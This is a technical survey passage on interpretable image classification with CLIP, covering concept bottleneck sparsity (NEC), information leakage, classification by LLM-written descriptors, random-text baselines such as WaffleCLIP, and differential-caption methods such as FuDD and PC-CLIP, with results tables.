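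Suppose someone adds the magpie, which also has a long tail, and copies the kestrel's weight for that concept. The copied weight is 2, 0 or −1, depending on which row training reached, or 1 with the squared penalty. The kestrel classifier is equally accurate in every case, but the copied weight may raise the magpie's score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Accuracy on seen classes is therefore no reason to expect a weight to transfer. For that, something else must have tied the weight to the concept's meaning.

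### Counting effective concepts

The limit of five non-zero weights per class that Srivastava and colleagues used to compare these models is one setting of their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC):

$$\text{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{W_{kj} \neq 0\}.$$

At an NEC of 5, a typical class vector must combine just five concept vectors, which makes it much harder to rebuild an arbitrary probe. To reach that number, training starts with a penalty strong enough to remove almost every weight, relaxes it step by step until the average is close to five, and then deletes the smallest weights to remove any excess.

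Their own model, VLG-CBM, also produces concept scores differently. Its concept layer learns to predict which concepts the object detector found in each training image. Some of those images are crops around a single detection, labelled only with that concept, which should discourage the layer from relying on the rest of the picture.

With LM4CV and an untrained, random concept layer added, the earlier comparison on CUB looks like this (accuracy in per cent):

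| Model | NEC of 5 | Average over six levels, 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| LM4CV | 3.63 | 15.25 |
| Random concept layer | 25.37 | 40.13 |
| Label-free model | 31.35 | 52.70 |
| LaBo | 41.97 | 59.27 |
| VLG-CBM | 60.38 | 66.03 |

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* still used the NEC 5 figures for the trained models in 2026, alongside 58.79% for its own MM-CBM. VLG-CBM beats the random layer by 35 points, but the label-free model beats it by only six, so the label-free model's carefully filtered concepts add little accuracy at this level of sparsity.

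LM4CV's score of 3.63% is due more to the measure than to its concepts. Every class in LM4CV uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves only five concepts to tell 200 species apart. Yan and colleagues reported 24.28% with eight concepts on the same type of network, so the drop is still surprisingly steep. Some of the difference may come from how Srivastava and colleagues reran the method.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) criticizes NEC for also limiting how many concepts the whole model can use. The paper instead counts how many concept contributions (weights times scores) are needed to account for most of each decision. Under this measure, a model can explain a typical prediction with five concepts and still use more concepts overall, with 2,572 on ImageNet compared with 2,343 under NEC.

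### Information leakage

The literature's name for the wider problem is information leakage: a concept score contains information that the concept itself does not. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, separates two forms of it. Let $C_j$ be the true value of concept $j$, $\hat{C}_j$ the model's internal representation of it, and $Y$ the class. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Task leakage occurs when

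$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y),$$

so that the representation of "hooked beak" reveals more about the species than the presence of a hooked beak does. Inter-concept leakage is the same excess with another concept in place of $Y$.

Ordinary training does not prevent either form. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that it requires the representation to predict its concept but never forbids it to encode other information, in the worst case the entire image. They add a second requirement, that the concept's true value also predict the representation, which penalises any other information the representation holds. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise adds a leakage penalty when training a model built on a vision-language network.

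Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how much leakage might contribute. They trained classifiers on the human annotations of each bird photograph, without the images, and the best reached 37.5% species accuracy. Concept models trained on the same list of concepts commonly exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one annotator per image, so a model without leakage could score higher than 37.5%. But when they forced each concept score to depend on a patch of the image only 33 pixels wide, the species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the information in the unrestricted scores therefore came from beyond any one patch.

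Espinosa Zarlenga argues against eliminating leakage, because real concept lists are incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales has to get the missing information some other way. On CUB, models that allow less task leakage lose more accuracy when concepts are missing. On this view, some leakage is benign if correcting the concepts by hand still improves the predictions. The argument is convincing for classes with training images but much weaker for unseen classes, because training shaped the leaked information to separate the seen ones.

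### What sparse, grounded bottlenecks leave open

One can reply that the random-word test discredits only long concept lists and dense weights, and that the words matter again when each class has a handful of concepts whose scores are trained on what a detector finds in the image. VLG-CBM's lead over the random layer supports this. So does a check on its explanations, in which keeping only five weights per class changed just 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, whereas the same cut changed most of LaBo's on CUB. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a different fix, adding a non-linear step inside the concept layer so that the two layers no longer collapse into one matrix. With that step, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the 100 ImageNet classes, though it stayed far above guessing.

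But how much protection sparsity gives depends on the underlying network. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the CUB comparison with a standard image network in place of CLIP, the random layer reached 68.91% at an NEC of 5, well ahead of the label-free model's 53.51% and only about seven points behind VLG-CBM's 75.79%. This is probably because the network had already learned to separate the same 200 species, so a few random mixtures of its outputs were enough to identify a class.

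A sparse explanation can also consist largely of wrong concepts. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) limited how many of CUB's 312 concepts could be active for each image and compared the active ones with the human annotations. Their most accurate model built on CLIP scores identified 83.2% of the birds, using about 51 concepts per image on average, but only 15% of those concepts were correct. In models that had learned the concepts from human labels, up to 54% of the active concepts were correct, with a classification accuracy of 77.5%. CLIP's own scores rank these fine-grained bird concepts barely better than chance, but the trained weights still produce good species predictions from those scores.

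A score restricted to a small part of the image may still come from the wrong part. In the patch-based model of Saralajew and colleagues, the highest-scoring patch lay near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model mostly scored wing, body and tail concepts from the head. Its training labels were the same for every image of a species, so any feature that identified the species predicted all its concepts. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

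VLG-CBM labels each image separately, but its detector searches an image only for the concepts on that class's own list. If "hooked beak" is on the kestrel's list but not the merlin's, every merlin image is labeled as lacking a hooked beak, even when the photograph clearly shows one. Training therefore encourages the concept layer to learn which species have the phrase on their lists, and a falcon species not seen in training is not among them.

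Even with perfect concept scores, a class's weights depend on the other classes in training, and a sparsity penalty can remove a concept they all share. If every bird seen in training has a hooked beak, the penalty sets the weight for that concept to zero for every class, including the kestrel. When a sparrow is added later, the hooked beak becomes one of the best ways to distinguish the two birds, but the kestrel class has no weight for it.

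## Classification by description, which gives every descriptor the same weight

A trained concept weight depends on which classes were in the training set. Classification by description avoids this by training no concept weights. Each class has a short list of descriptors, and every descriptor counts equally, so adding a class requires only a new list.

### Writing a list instead of training a row

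Menon and Vondrick (2022) introduced the method in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*. They ask GPT-3 which features are useful for recognising a class in a photo and end the prompt with a hyphen, so that the answer comes back as a bulleted list. For a lemur, the list includes "long tail", "large eyes" and "clawed hands and feet". If $D(k)$ is the list for class $k$, and $t_d$ is the text vector of descriptor $d$, the score of the class is the mean similarity

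$$z_k = \frac{1}{|D(k)|} \sum_{d \in D(k)} \cos(v, t_d).$$

Row $k$ of the matrix $W$ contains $1/|D(k)|$ for class $k$'s own descriptors and 0 for all others. Every row adds up to 1, so a new row is on the same scale as the old ones. The hand-written zebra row failed because the trained rows had no fixed scale to match.

Suppose a classifier knows tigers and horses, and someone shows it a zebra. CLIP gives these scores:

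| Class | Descriptors and scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | orange fur 0.18, black stripes 0.29, long whiskers 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Horse | hooves 0.26, flowing mane 0.22, long face 0.24 | 0.24 |

The classifier predicts "horse". To add the zebra, we write "black and white stripes", "hooves" and "short upright mane". If CLIP scores these at 0.31, 0.26 and 0.27, the zebra's mean score is 0.28 and the prediction changes to "zebra". Adding the zebra doesn't change the scores for tiger and horse, and it requires no zebra photographs.

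Menon and Vondrick include the class name in every text that CLIP compares with the image, so they score "zebra, which has hooves" rather than "hooves" alone. They do this because many descriptors are relative to the class. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

With a small CLIP model, descriptors raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0%. Most of that gain disappeared when Menon and Vondrick gave both methods the 80 prompt templates that OpenAI had written for ImageNet. Accuracy was then 63.4% without descriptors and 63.8% with them.

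As with LaBo, GPT-3 sometimes takes a class name in the wrong sense. For "Vespa", the scooter in ImageNet, it described a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian. CLIP can also misread a correct descriptor. "Jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" scored high on stock photos of jaguars, apparently because of the word "stocky". Users can correct such errors by editing the text, without retraining.

Menon and Vondrick also tested two things that became famous only after CLIP's training, the Ever Given (the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021) and the online game Wordle. They added pictures of each to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and checked the ten images that scored highest for each new class. With descriptors, the top ten included all the added pictures. With names alone, CLIP found no Wordle pictures and 10% of the ships, and the one ship it found had its name written on it.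 The paper reports adding five pictures per class, but the 10% and a mention of nine missed ships suggest ten.

According to Menon and Vondrick, the descriptors in this test did not need the class name. The result suggests that a description alone can sometimes identify something absent from CLIP's training data. But the test covered only two classes, and finding a distinctive object among everyday photographs is easier than telling 200 bird species apart. The test also used the 2021 version of CLIP, and the training data of newer models probably includes both classes.

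### Removing the class name

For ordinary classes, CLIP usually knows the name already, so the accuracy could come from the name, the descriptors or both. Zhang and colleagues separated the two in their tests of ALBM by deleting class names from Menon and Vondrick's descriptors. They also tried longer descriptions that they had generated with GPT-4o, which cover up to 55 attributes per class. With a large CLIP model and no training, accuracies in per cent were:

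| Dataset | CLIP with class names | Menon and Vondrick's descriptors alone | ALBM's descriptions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.4 | 23.4 | 64.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 63.4 | 3.9 | 25.0 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 91.0 | 15.2 | 75.4 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 93.6 | 11.9 | 35.9 |

Random guessing would give 0.1% on ImageNet and 0.5% on CUB, so the original descriptors contain some information about the classes, but they are far less accurate than the class name alone. The longer descriptions do much better on ImageNet and food, which shows that part of the problem was the quality of the original lists. But some of the longer descriptions nearly name the class. The description of baby back ribs mentions "pork ribs", and that of the Boeing 727-200 calls it a variant of the Boeing 727 series. On birds and pets, where a description has to rely more on details of appearance, accuracy is still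 close to 40 points or more below that of the names.

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, went further and gave each class descriptors from other classes. Their results for Menon and Vondrick's method on CUB, again in per cent:

| Descriptors | With class names | Without class names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.78 | 5.89 |
| Swapped between classes | 52.88 | 0.59 |

CLIP scored 52.02% with the class names alone. Adding the wrong descriptors to the names raised accuracy slightly, and using the right descriptors instead raised it by less than another percentage point. Without the names, swapping the descriptors reduced accuracy to chance, as expected.

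Pham and colleagues also replaced the common names with scientific ones, such as "Passerina ciris" for "Painted Bunting", and kept the correct descriptors. Accuracy fell from 53.78% to 7.66%. This test is probably the best available simulation of a new species, because it removes the familiar name but keeps the same birds and descriptions.

It is less clear whether the fault lies in the descriptors or in how CLIP processes them. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 12 body parts of each species and gave all 200 descriptions to GPT-4V, a version of the model that accepts images. GPT-4V matched 69.4% of the test photographs to the right species, though it may have recognised some birds without using the descriptions. Their own model, PEEB, compares each description with the corresponding part of the bird and uses no class names. It reached 64.33%, and swapping the descriptions reduced this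 to 0.88%, so its accuracy depends on the text. PEEB shows that a model can learn to match images to descriptions of birds, but it had trained on about 290,000 photographs covering nearly every known bird species, including the 200 in the test, so the 64.33% is not a result for unseen classes.

Another weakness of the lists is that a language model writes them without seeing the images. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of strawberries, which a language model will describe as red, although in a dataset of sketches they are colourless line drawings. In the paper's test, removing the class names lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.5% to 15.5%. Choosing the attributes by their fit to the images raised it to 23.8%, still without class names. Most of the gap remains, and the method requires images from the dataset.

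### Random characters in place of descriptors

If descriptors contribute so little, why does adding them to the name help at all? Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this by replacing them with nonsense. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the class name and attaches random words or strings such as "jmhj, !J#m", then averages over 30 such texts per class. Average accuracy over eight datasets, with a small CLIP model:

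| Text attached to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for the class | 58.56% |
| One random set of GPT-3's descriptors, the same for all classes | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |

Unlike the random-word test of trained concept weights, WaffleCLIP trains nothing, so its accuracy comes from the class name in each text. A rough model shows how averaging can help. Write the vector of a text that joins class $k$ to ending $d$ as

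$$t_{kd} = a_k + b_d + r_{kd},$$

where $a_k$ depends on the class name, $b_d$ on the ending, and $r_{kd}$ on the particular combination. If every class uses the same endings, the average of $b_d$ is the same for all classes and can't affect which one wins. The average of $r_{kd}$ shrinks as the number of endings grows, provided the combinations vary independently. What remains is mainly $a_k$, a steadier estimate of the class name than any single text gives. The text encoder is not really additive, and Roth and colleagues got no such benefit from adding random noise directly to the class vectors, so the variation apparently has to come from actual text.

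Real descriptors have somewhat different effects from random text. Giving each class another class's complete list of descriptors lowered average accuracy to 55.03%, below plain CLIP. The drop was concentrated in certain datasets, with accuracy falling by almost ten points on satellite images but not at all on CUB. GPT-3's descriptors also corrected more of CLIP's individual predictions than random text did, but they introduced more errors too. When the prompts already contained random text and a general category, such as "food", adding the descriptors raised the average from 59.47% to 60.21%, but it made no improvement on three further datasets.

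These results also affect how we should read the method's explanations, which show how well each descriptor matches the image. A high score for "kestrel, which has a hooked beak" may simply mean that the image looks like a kestrel, whether or not the beak is visible. The method can accept any new class for which someone can write a list of descriptors, but if CLIP knows the class's name, a correct answer is weak evidence that the listed features produced it.

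*Beyond Accuracy* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes other measures of descriptor quality, because accuracy doesn't distinguish real descriptors from random ones. One measure removes the class names, pools the descriptors of all classes and represents each image by its scores on the whole pool. For each image, it finds the images with the most similar scores and checks how many are also neighbours in DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without text. Random descriptors had much lower alignment with DINOv2 than GPT-3's descriptors, despite comparable accuracy. Using the class names as the pool gave the highest alignment.

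This measure shows whether a set of texts captures visual differences between images, but not whether a descriptor is true of its class, because pooling discards the link between descriptors and classes. Swapping the kestrel's descriptors with the zebra's would leave the alignment score unchanged.

Lin and colleagues also search a large public dataset, used as a stand-in for CLIP's pretraining data, for the captions most similar to each descriptor. They then measure how well those captions match their own images. The match tended to be worse for common descriptors than for rare ones, perhaps because words like "animal" fit too many different pictures. On CIFAR-100 and CUB, this measure and accuracy both rose as a method called ESCHER repeatedly rewrote its descriptors.

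### What equal weights cost

Equal weighting also ignores how informative each descriptor is. A kestrel and a merlin, two small falcons, might each have five descriptors, with no class names in the texts. Four are the same for both birds, and the fifth is "rusty back" for the kestrel and "slate-grey back" for the merlin. On a photograph of a kestrel, these two descriptors score 0.30 and 0.24. The shared descriptors add the same amount to both class scores, so the kestrel's score is higher by $(0.30 - 0.24)/5 = 0.012$.

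Suppose GPT-3 wrote "curved bill" on the merlin's list where the kestrel's has "hooked beak", and CLIP scores the first phrase 0.07 higher. The merlin now wins by $(0.07 - 0.06)/5 = 0.002$ because of a difference in wording. With a weight of 0.6 on the back descriptor and 0.1 on each of the other four, the kestrel would still win by $0.6(0.06) - 0.1(0.07) = 0.029$.

On Stanford Cars, Roth and colleagues found that descriptors lowered accuracy from 58.54% to 57.08%, while random text raised it slightly. They suspect that different BMW models received similar generic BMW descriptors, which moved their class vectors too close together.

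Each descriptor added to a list also reduces the influence of the others. As with trained weights, the classifier combines the texts of a class into a single vector, here by taking their plain average. Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embracing Diversity* that using a single vector lowers accuracy on unusual members of a class. Plain CLIP, which also uses one vector per class, recognised 84.5% of typical foxes but 52.0% of Arctic foxes.

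Their alternative is to write many texts per class, covering different kinds, states and surroundings, and average only the 16 that best match the image. The average can then include a text such as "Arctic fox" for a white fox and omit it for a red one. Over nine datasets, average accuracy was 62.55%, compared with 61.64% for averaging all descriptors and 60.74% for plain CLIP. On the hardest fifth of classes, it was 30.46%, compared with 28.69% and 28.96%.

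In tests by Roth and colleagues, using only the best-matching text lowered average accuracy over 11 datasets from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP. With only one text, a misleading match is enough to change the answer. Using 16 texts reduces that risk, and the rule works for new classes without training. But it selects the texts that fit the image best, and these don't always distinguish the class. If "hooked beak" fits the photograph well, it will count for every falcon class whose list includes it.

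### Estimating weights from unlabelled images

A classifier can also learn from unlabeled photographs how much each text should count for each class. *CARPRT* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this, starting with 247 prompt templates, such as "a photo of a" or "an aerial view of", and inserting every class name into each. The aerial template suits an airport much better than an apple, so one set of weights doesn't suit all classes well.

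For each template $i$, CLIP first assigns every unlabelled image to its best-matching class. Let $X_{ik}$ be the images assigned to class $k$, and $s_{ik}(x)$ the similarity of image $x$ to the text for that template and class. The method averages the similarities and turns the averages into weights:

$$u_{ik} = \frac{1}{|X_{ik}|}\sum_{x \in X_{ik}} s_{ik}(x), \qquad w_{ik} = \frac{\exp(u_{ik}/\tau)}{\sum_{i'} \exp(u_{i'k}/\tau)}.$$

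Each class's weights add up to 1, and $\tau$ sets how strongly they favour the best templates. For dalmatians, templates that mention pets got high weights and those for aerial views got low ones. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 64.26% with equal weights, 65.13% with one set of weights shared by all classes, and 67.45% with separate weights for each class.

The gain was smaller when language models had written the texts. For one such collection, CuPL, class-specific weights raised average accuracy over ten datasets from 67.01% to 67.91%. This setting is closer to classification by description, so the small gain suggests that reweighting fixes only a small part of the problem. The formula also gives high weights to texts that match a class's images closely, even if they match other classes just as well, so it could weight "hooked beak" highly for every falcon. Other researchers select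 descriptions by how well they separate similar classes.

Dong and colleagues' method needs no labels or training for a new class, but it needs images of that class, and they found the weights less reliable for classes with very few images. The method also depends on the class name, because CLIP uses texts containing that name to decide which images set the weights. When Pham and colleagues gave CLIP only the scientific names of the birds in CUB, it identified 5.95% of them. If Dong and colleagues' method used names that unfamiliar, most of the images that set a species' weights would show other birds.

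## Captions that state how one class differs from another

If a language model describes a sparrow without knowing which other classes are in the dataset, it will probably mention that the bird is brown. That helps to distinguish a sparrow from a yellow goldfinch, but wrens are brown too, and a sparrow differs from a wren in its conical bill (Esfandiarpoor and Bach, *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions*, 2024). Classification by description can't tailor a description to the other classes, because the language model receives only one class name at a time. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing descriptions for five datasets, including the bird dataset CUB, often lack the precise details that identify a class.

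A differential caption states how one class differs visually from another. A language model can write one from two class names alone, so it can do so even for a class that has no training photographs.

### FuDD

Esfandiarpoor and Bach's method, FuDD, starts with ordinary zero-shot classification. CLIP compares the image with a plain text prompt for each class, and the $k$ best-matching classes form a shortlist $A$. If the image shows a cat, the shortlist might include the British shorthair, the Bengal and the Abyssinian but exclude the boxer, a dog.

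For every pair of classes on the shortlist, GPT-3.5 then receives the two class names and writes captions for the visible differences between them. Each answer consists of a characteristic and one caption per class. In the paper's example, the characteristic is bill colour, and the captions describe a yellow bill for the black-footed albatross and a pink one for the Laysan albatross. Black-footed albatrosses have dark bills, so such captions can be wrong.

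Let $D_{c|c'}$ be the captions about class $c$ from its comparison with class $c'$. FuDD pools the captions from all of a class's comparisons and averages their text vectors $t_d$:

$$D'_c = \bigcup_{c' \in A,\; c' \neq c} D_{c|c'}, \qquad h_c = \frac{1}{|D'_c|} \sum_{d \in D'_c} t_d.$$

In a second round, CLIP compares the image with the vectors $h_c$ of only the shortlisted classes and predicts the closest class. The captions within each class still have equal weight, as in classification by description. But the shortlist changes from image to image, so a class no longer has one fixed row of weights.

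The shortlist keeps the number of comparisons manageable. With $n$ classes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the 200 bird classes in CUB give 19,900 pairs, while a shortlist of 10 gives 45. Captions can also be stored and reused for other images. Esfandiarpoor and Bach paid $0.78 per 1,000 pairs. At that price, all the pairs in CUB cost about $15, and all 499,500 in ImageNet would have cost $388. For ImageNet, they bought captions only for pairs that a small CLIP model tended to confuse, for $60.

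FuDD's results, from 2024, with a large CLIP model (accuracy in per cent):

| Dataset | Class name | Ordinary descriptors | FuDD, shortlist of 10 | FuDD, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 63.48 | 65.15 | 65.90 | 66.03 |
| Flowers102 | 75.12 | 75.98 | 78.76 | 79.67 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 56.82 | 46.69 | 60.64 | 60.64 |
| ImageNet | 74.85 | 76.37 | 76.70 | 77.00 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 67.4 | 67.5 | 69.6 | 69.9 |

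FuDD's average gain over ordinary descriptors was 2.4 points, but much of that came from the satellite image dataset, where ordinary descriptors had sharply reduced accuracy. The average gain on the other 11 datasets was about 1.4 points. Most of FuDD's improvement came from comparing the five most likely classes.

Esfandiarpoor and Bach also tested whether the captions had to state differences. For each image, they replaced FuDD's captions with captions about properties that the shortlist's comparisons had not used. They repeated every caption in both versions with about 80 different openings, such as "a snapshot of a", so that each version averaged many texts. The differential captions did better on all nine datasets, by about one point on average, which suggests that stating differences helps a little.

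A correct caption doesn't always help to tell two classes apart. When Llama 2, a smaller language model, wrote captions for satellite images, 82% of a sample were correct, but only 19% were useful for telling the classes apart. For example, it described farmland as "a type of land cover with cropland". After fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's captions for ImageNet, Llama 2 wrote more about colour, texture and shape. The share of useful captions rose to 48%, and accuracy with the large CLIP model rose from 37.78% to 61.19%.

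### Finding similar classes from their names

*Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) starts from the gap between CLIP's top-1 and top-5 accuracy. On CUB's bird images, a small CLIP model ranked the right species first 51.36% of the time and in the top five 83.48% of the time, so most of its errors were confusions among a few similar classes.

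Comparing the text vectors of the class names identifies each class's nearest neighbours before any image is classified. For each class, GPT-4o then lists features that distinguish it from each of its nearest neighbours, usually 5 to 20 of them. Each class uses the same list for every image, so this is classification by description with better-chosen descriptors. Naming a similar class also clarifies ambiguous words such as "banded", for which a language model may otherwise describe a snake instead of a texture.

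Lee and colleagues tested the descriptors with and without the class name in each text:

| Texts | CUB, with names | CUB, without | 13 datasets, with names | 13 datasets, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 51.36% | – | 57.55% | – |
| Ordinary descriptors | 53.61% | 4.45% | 59.05% | 23.74% |
| Comparative descriptors | 54.09% | 18.62% | 59.97% | 34.67% |

Comparative descriptors greatly improve accuracy when class names are left out of the text. On CUB, they are four times as accurate as ordinary descriptors, though still far less accurate than the class name alone. When names are included, the average gain is less than one point, and some of that comes from having more texts. When Lee and colleagues drew five descriptors per class at random from each kind of list, the average accuracies were 58.66% and 58.31%.

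Keeping only the descriptors closest to the mean image vector of their class raised the average accuracy with class names further, to 62.37%. This selection reached 60.88% with one photograph per class, but it can't be used for a class with no photographs. It also tends to keep near-duplicates, such as "short, rounded ear" and "small, rounded ears". For aircraft and cars, many of the differences GPT-4o listed were real but not visible in the images, such as seating arrangements and engines.

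Other methods choose the comparisons differently. *ChatGPT-Powered Hierarchical Comparisons for Image Classification* (2023) has the language model compare broad groups first and then the classes within them. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) uses an existing tree of categories and compares each class only with its neighbours in the tree and the neighbours of its parent categories. *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026) lists all the other classes in the prompt and asks for short concepts that distinguish the class from them.

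### Counting the class name once

FuDD and the comparative descriptors put the class name into every text. WaffleCLIP showed that averaging many texts with the name in them raises accuracy even if the rest is gibberish, and FuDD can average up to 1,842 texts per class. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, designed a test that rules this effect out. Each class gets exactly one text with its name, and its other texts must not contain the name. Apart from a constant factor, the score of class $c$ is

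$$z_c = w \cos(v, t_c) + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{d \in D(c)} \cos(v, t_d),$$

where $t_c$ is the vector of the text with the name, $D(c)$ holds the $m$ nameless descriptors, and $w$ sets how much the name counts.

They also propose a way to choose the descriptors. It begins with a pool of descriptors for all classes and some labelled images of each class. Let $S_{cd}$ be the average similarity of descriptor $d$ to the images of class $c$. For a new image, CLIP picks a shortlist $A$ of three classes by name. For each shortlisted class $a$, the method looks for descriptors with a large average lead over the other two:

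$$\Delta_a(d) = \frac{1}{|A|-1} \sum_{a' \in A,\; a' \neq a} \left(S_{ad} - S_{a'd}\right).$$

It keeps the five descriptors that fit one class better than the other by the largest margin. "Is a seabird" fits both an albatross and a penguin, so its margin is small, whereas "sailing through the air" should fit the albatross much better. A descriptor may come from any class's list, as long as it fits the images.

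Accuracies with a small CLIP model, in per cent:

| Texts added to one class name | CUB | Flowers102 | EuroSAT | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.69 | 62.81 | 40.92 | 61.87 |
| Ordinary descriptors | 51.79 | 62.97 | 43.31 | 61.99 |
| The same descriptors, assigned to classes at random | 52.00 | 62.81 | 41.46 | 61.88 |
| Descriptors from comparing confused classes | 52.24 | 62.90 | 46.97 | 62.03 |
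| Five selected from the ordinary descriptors | 53.80 | 66.37 | 49.89 | 62.57 |
| Five selected from a random pool | 52.31 | 66.12 | 40.82 | 62.18 |

Ma and colleagues report the best result over all values of $w$. A very large $w$ reproduces plain CLIP, so no row can fall much below the first one. Leads of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little. Ordinary descriptors add almost nothing except on satellite images, and randomly assigned descriptors do about as well. Descriptors from comparisons clearly help on satellite images but barely help elsewhere.

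Selection helps more, but it uses labelled images, from 20 per class for flowers to 1,000 for satellite images. On flowers, selecting from a random pool gave nearly the whole gain (last row), so most of the useful information there must have come from the images rather than from the meaning of the pool's contents. That meaning mattered more on birds and satellite images.

With the class name's weight set to zero, the selected descriptors reached 41.53% on CUB, compared with 3.47% for a language model's own assignments. This comparison overstates the benefit of selection, because CLIP had already used the class names to narrow 200 species to three. Judging by Lee and colleagues' top-one and top-five figures, the right species is on such a shortlist for between 51% and 83% of images, so picking one of the three at random would be right 17% to 28% of the time. The selected descriptors beat that,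 but by much less than they beat 3.47%.

### Whether CLIP understands a difference

All these captions describe one class at a time. Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*, tested whether CLIP can use a text that states a difference outright. Take two images with vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, and a text such as "the first image is larger", meaning that it shows the larger animal. If $t$ is the vector of a text that is true of the pair, CLIP gets the pair right when

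$$(v_1 - v_2) \cdot t > 0.$$

Guessing would be right half the time, and CLIP did little better. Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned its text encoder. They took 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and had a language model describe the difference between pairs of captions. After filtering, this gave about 560,000 texts. Training moved the vector of each text towards the difference between the two image vectors. The resulting model, PC-CLIP, improved on all four tests (accuracy in per cent):

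| Test | CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned on the original captions | PC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 (listed properties) | 51.74 | 50.93 | 58.52 |
| CIFAR-100 (size) | 54.92 | 55.12 | 67.44 |
| CUB (differences between captions) | 53.32 | 55.62 | 67.55 |
| Flowers102 (colour) | 52.97 | 53.62 | 64.91 |

The middle column shows that training on the same photographs without the comparisons has almost no effect.

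To use such texts in classification, Sam and colleagues correct the vector of one class with the help of another. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the text vectors of two classes, and $f_{B-A}$ is the vector of a text saying how B differs from A, the new vector for A is

$$f'_A = \alpha f_A + (1-\alpha)(f_B - f_{B-A}).$$

Starting from "lobster" and subtracting what distinguishes lobsters from crabs should lead to "crab". The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the original vector to keep. The method was applied to the three most confused pairs of classes in each of five datasets, using labelled images to find the pairs.

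On the classes in those pairs, the change in plain CLIP's accuracy ranged from a 3.40-point drop on satellite images to a 3.01-point rise on flowers. PC-CLIP's accuracy rose on every dataset, from 0.57 points on birds to 9.38 on flowers. Over all classes, PC-CLIP gained 3.15 points on satellite images, which have only ten classes, and less than one point on flowers. Its accuracy barely changed on the other three datasets.

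The subtraction works only if $f_A - f_B$ points the same way as the vector of the text describing that difference, and measurements of these vectors help explain the mixed results. For CLIP, the cosine distance between the two was between 0.92 and 1.19, where 1 means a right angle, so they were nearly unrelated. Fine-tuning lowered every distance, but on CUB only from 1.19 to 1.07, so the vectors were still slightly more than a right angle apart.

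This failure doesn't rule out FuDD, because its captions only require CLIP to recognise a feature such as a conical bill. The comparison comes from the difference between two ordinary scores. But some of FuDD's captions are relative. One describes the Tennessee warbler as "smaller in size" because it was being compared with a Caspian tern, which the caption doesn't mention.

Models that generate text can take two images as input, but they have also had trouble with fine differences. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs of very similar images. Even the best model scored more than 30 points below people on some kinds of question. The widest gaps were in position, timing and viewpoint, which matter less than colour or shape for naming a species.

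### Descriptor sets found on training images

Searching over images might reveal what distinguishes two classes when a language model lacks that information. Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick (2024) run such a search without class names in *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*. They begin with arbitrary descriptors and measure how well each set classifies labelled training images. A language model then receives earlier sets for a class, ordered from worst to best, and proposes a new one. If the new set lowers the error, it is added to the pool of examples for later rounds.

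They tested the method on five groups of five or six similar species, including lichens, wrasses and manzanita shrubs. Its average accuracy was 50%, compared with 30% for classification by description, even though the latter was given the class names. The figures seem to rest on only 50 or 60 test photographs per group, but the lead is large and appears in all five groups. The search also worked on two sets of invented objects that an image generator had drawn from nonsense words, with accuracies of 79.2% and 59.4%, so it can describe things that have no useful name.

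The search finds descriptors that separate the classes it was run on. Early descriptors for the greenleaf manzanita mentioned its green leaves, but the search dropped them because the other manzanitas have green leaves too. The squirreltail is the only grass in its group that commonly grows in dry places, and its final descriptors were names of desert plants. A new shrub with red leaves would make "green" useful again, and a new desert grass would match the squirreltail's descriptors at least as well as the squirreltail does.

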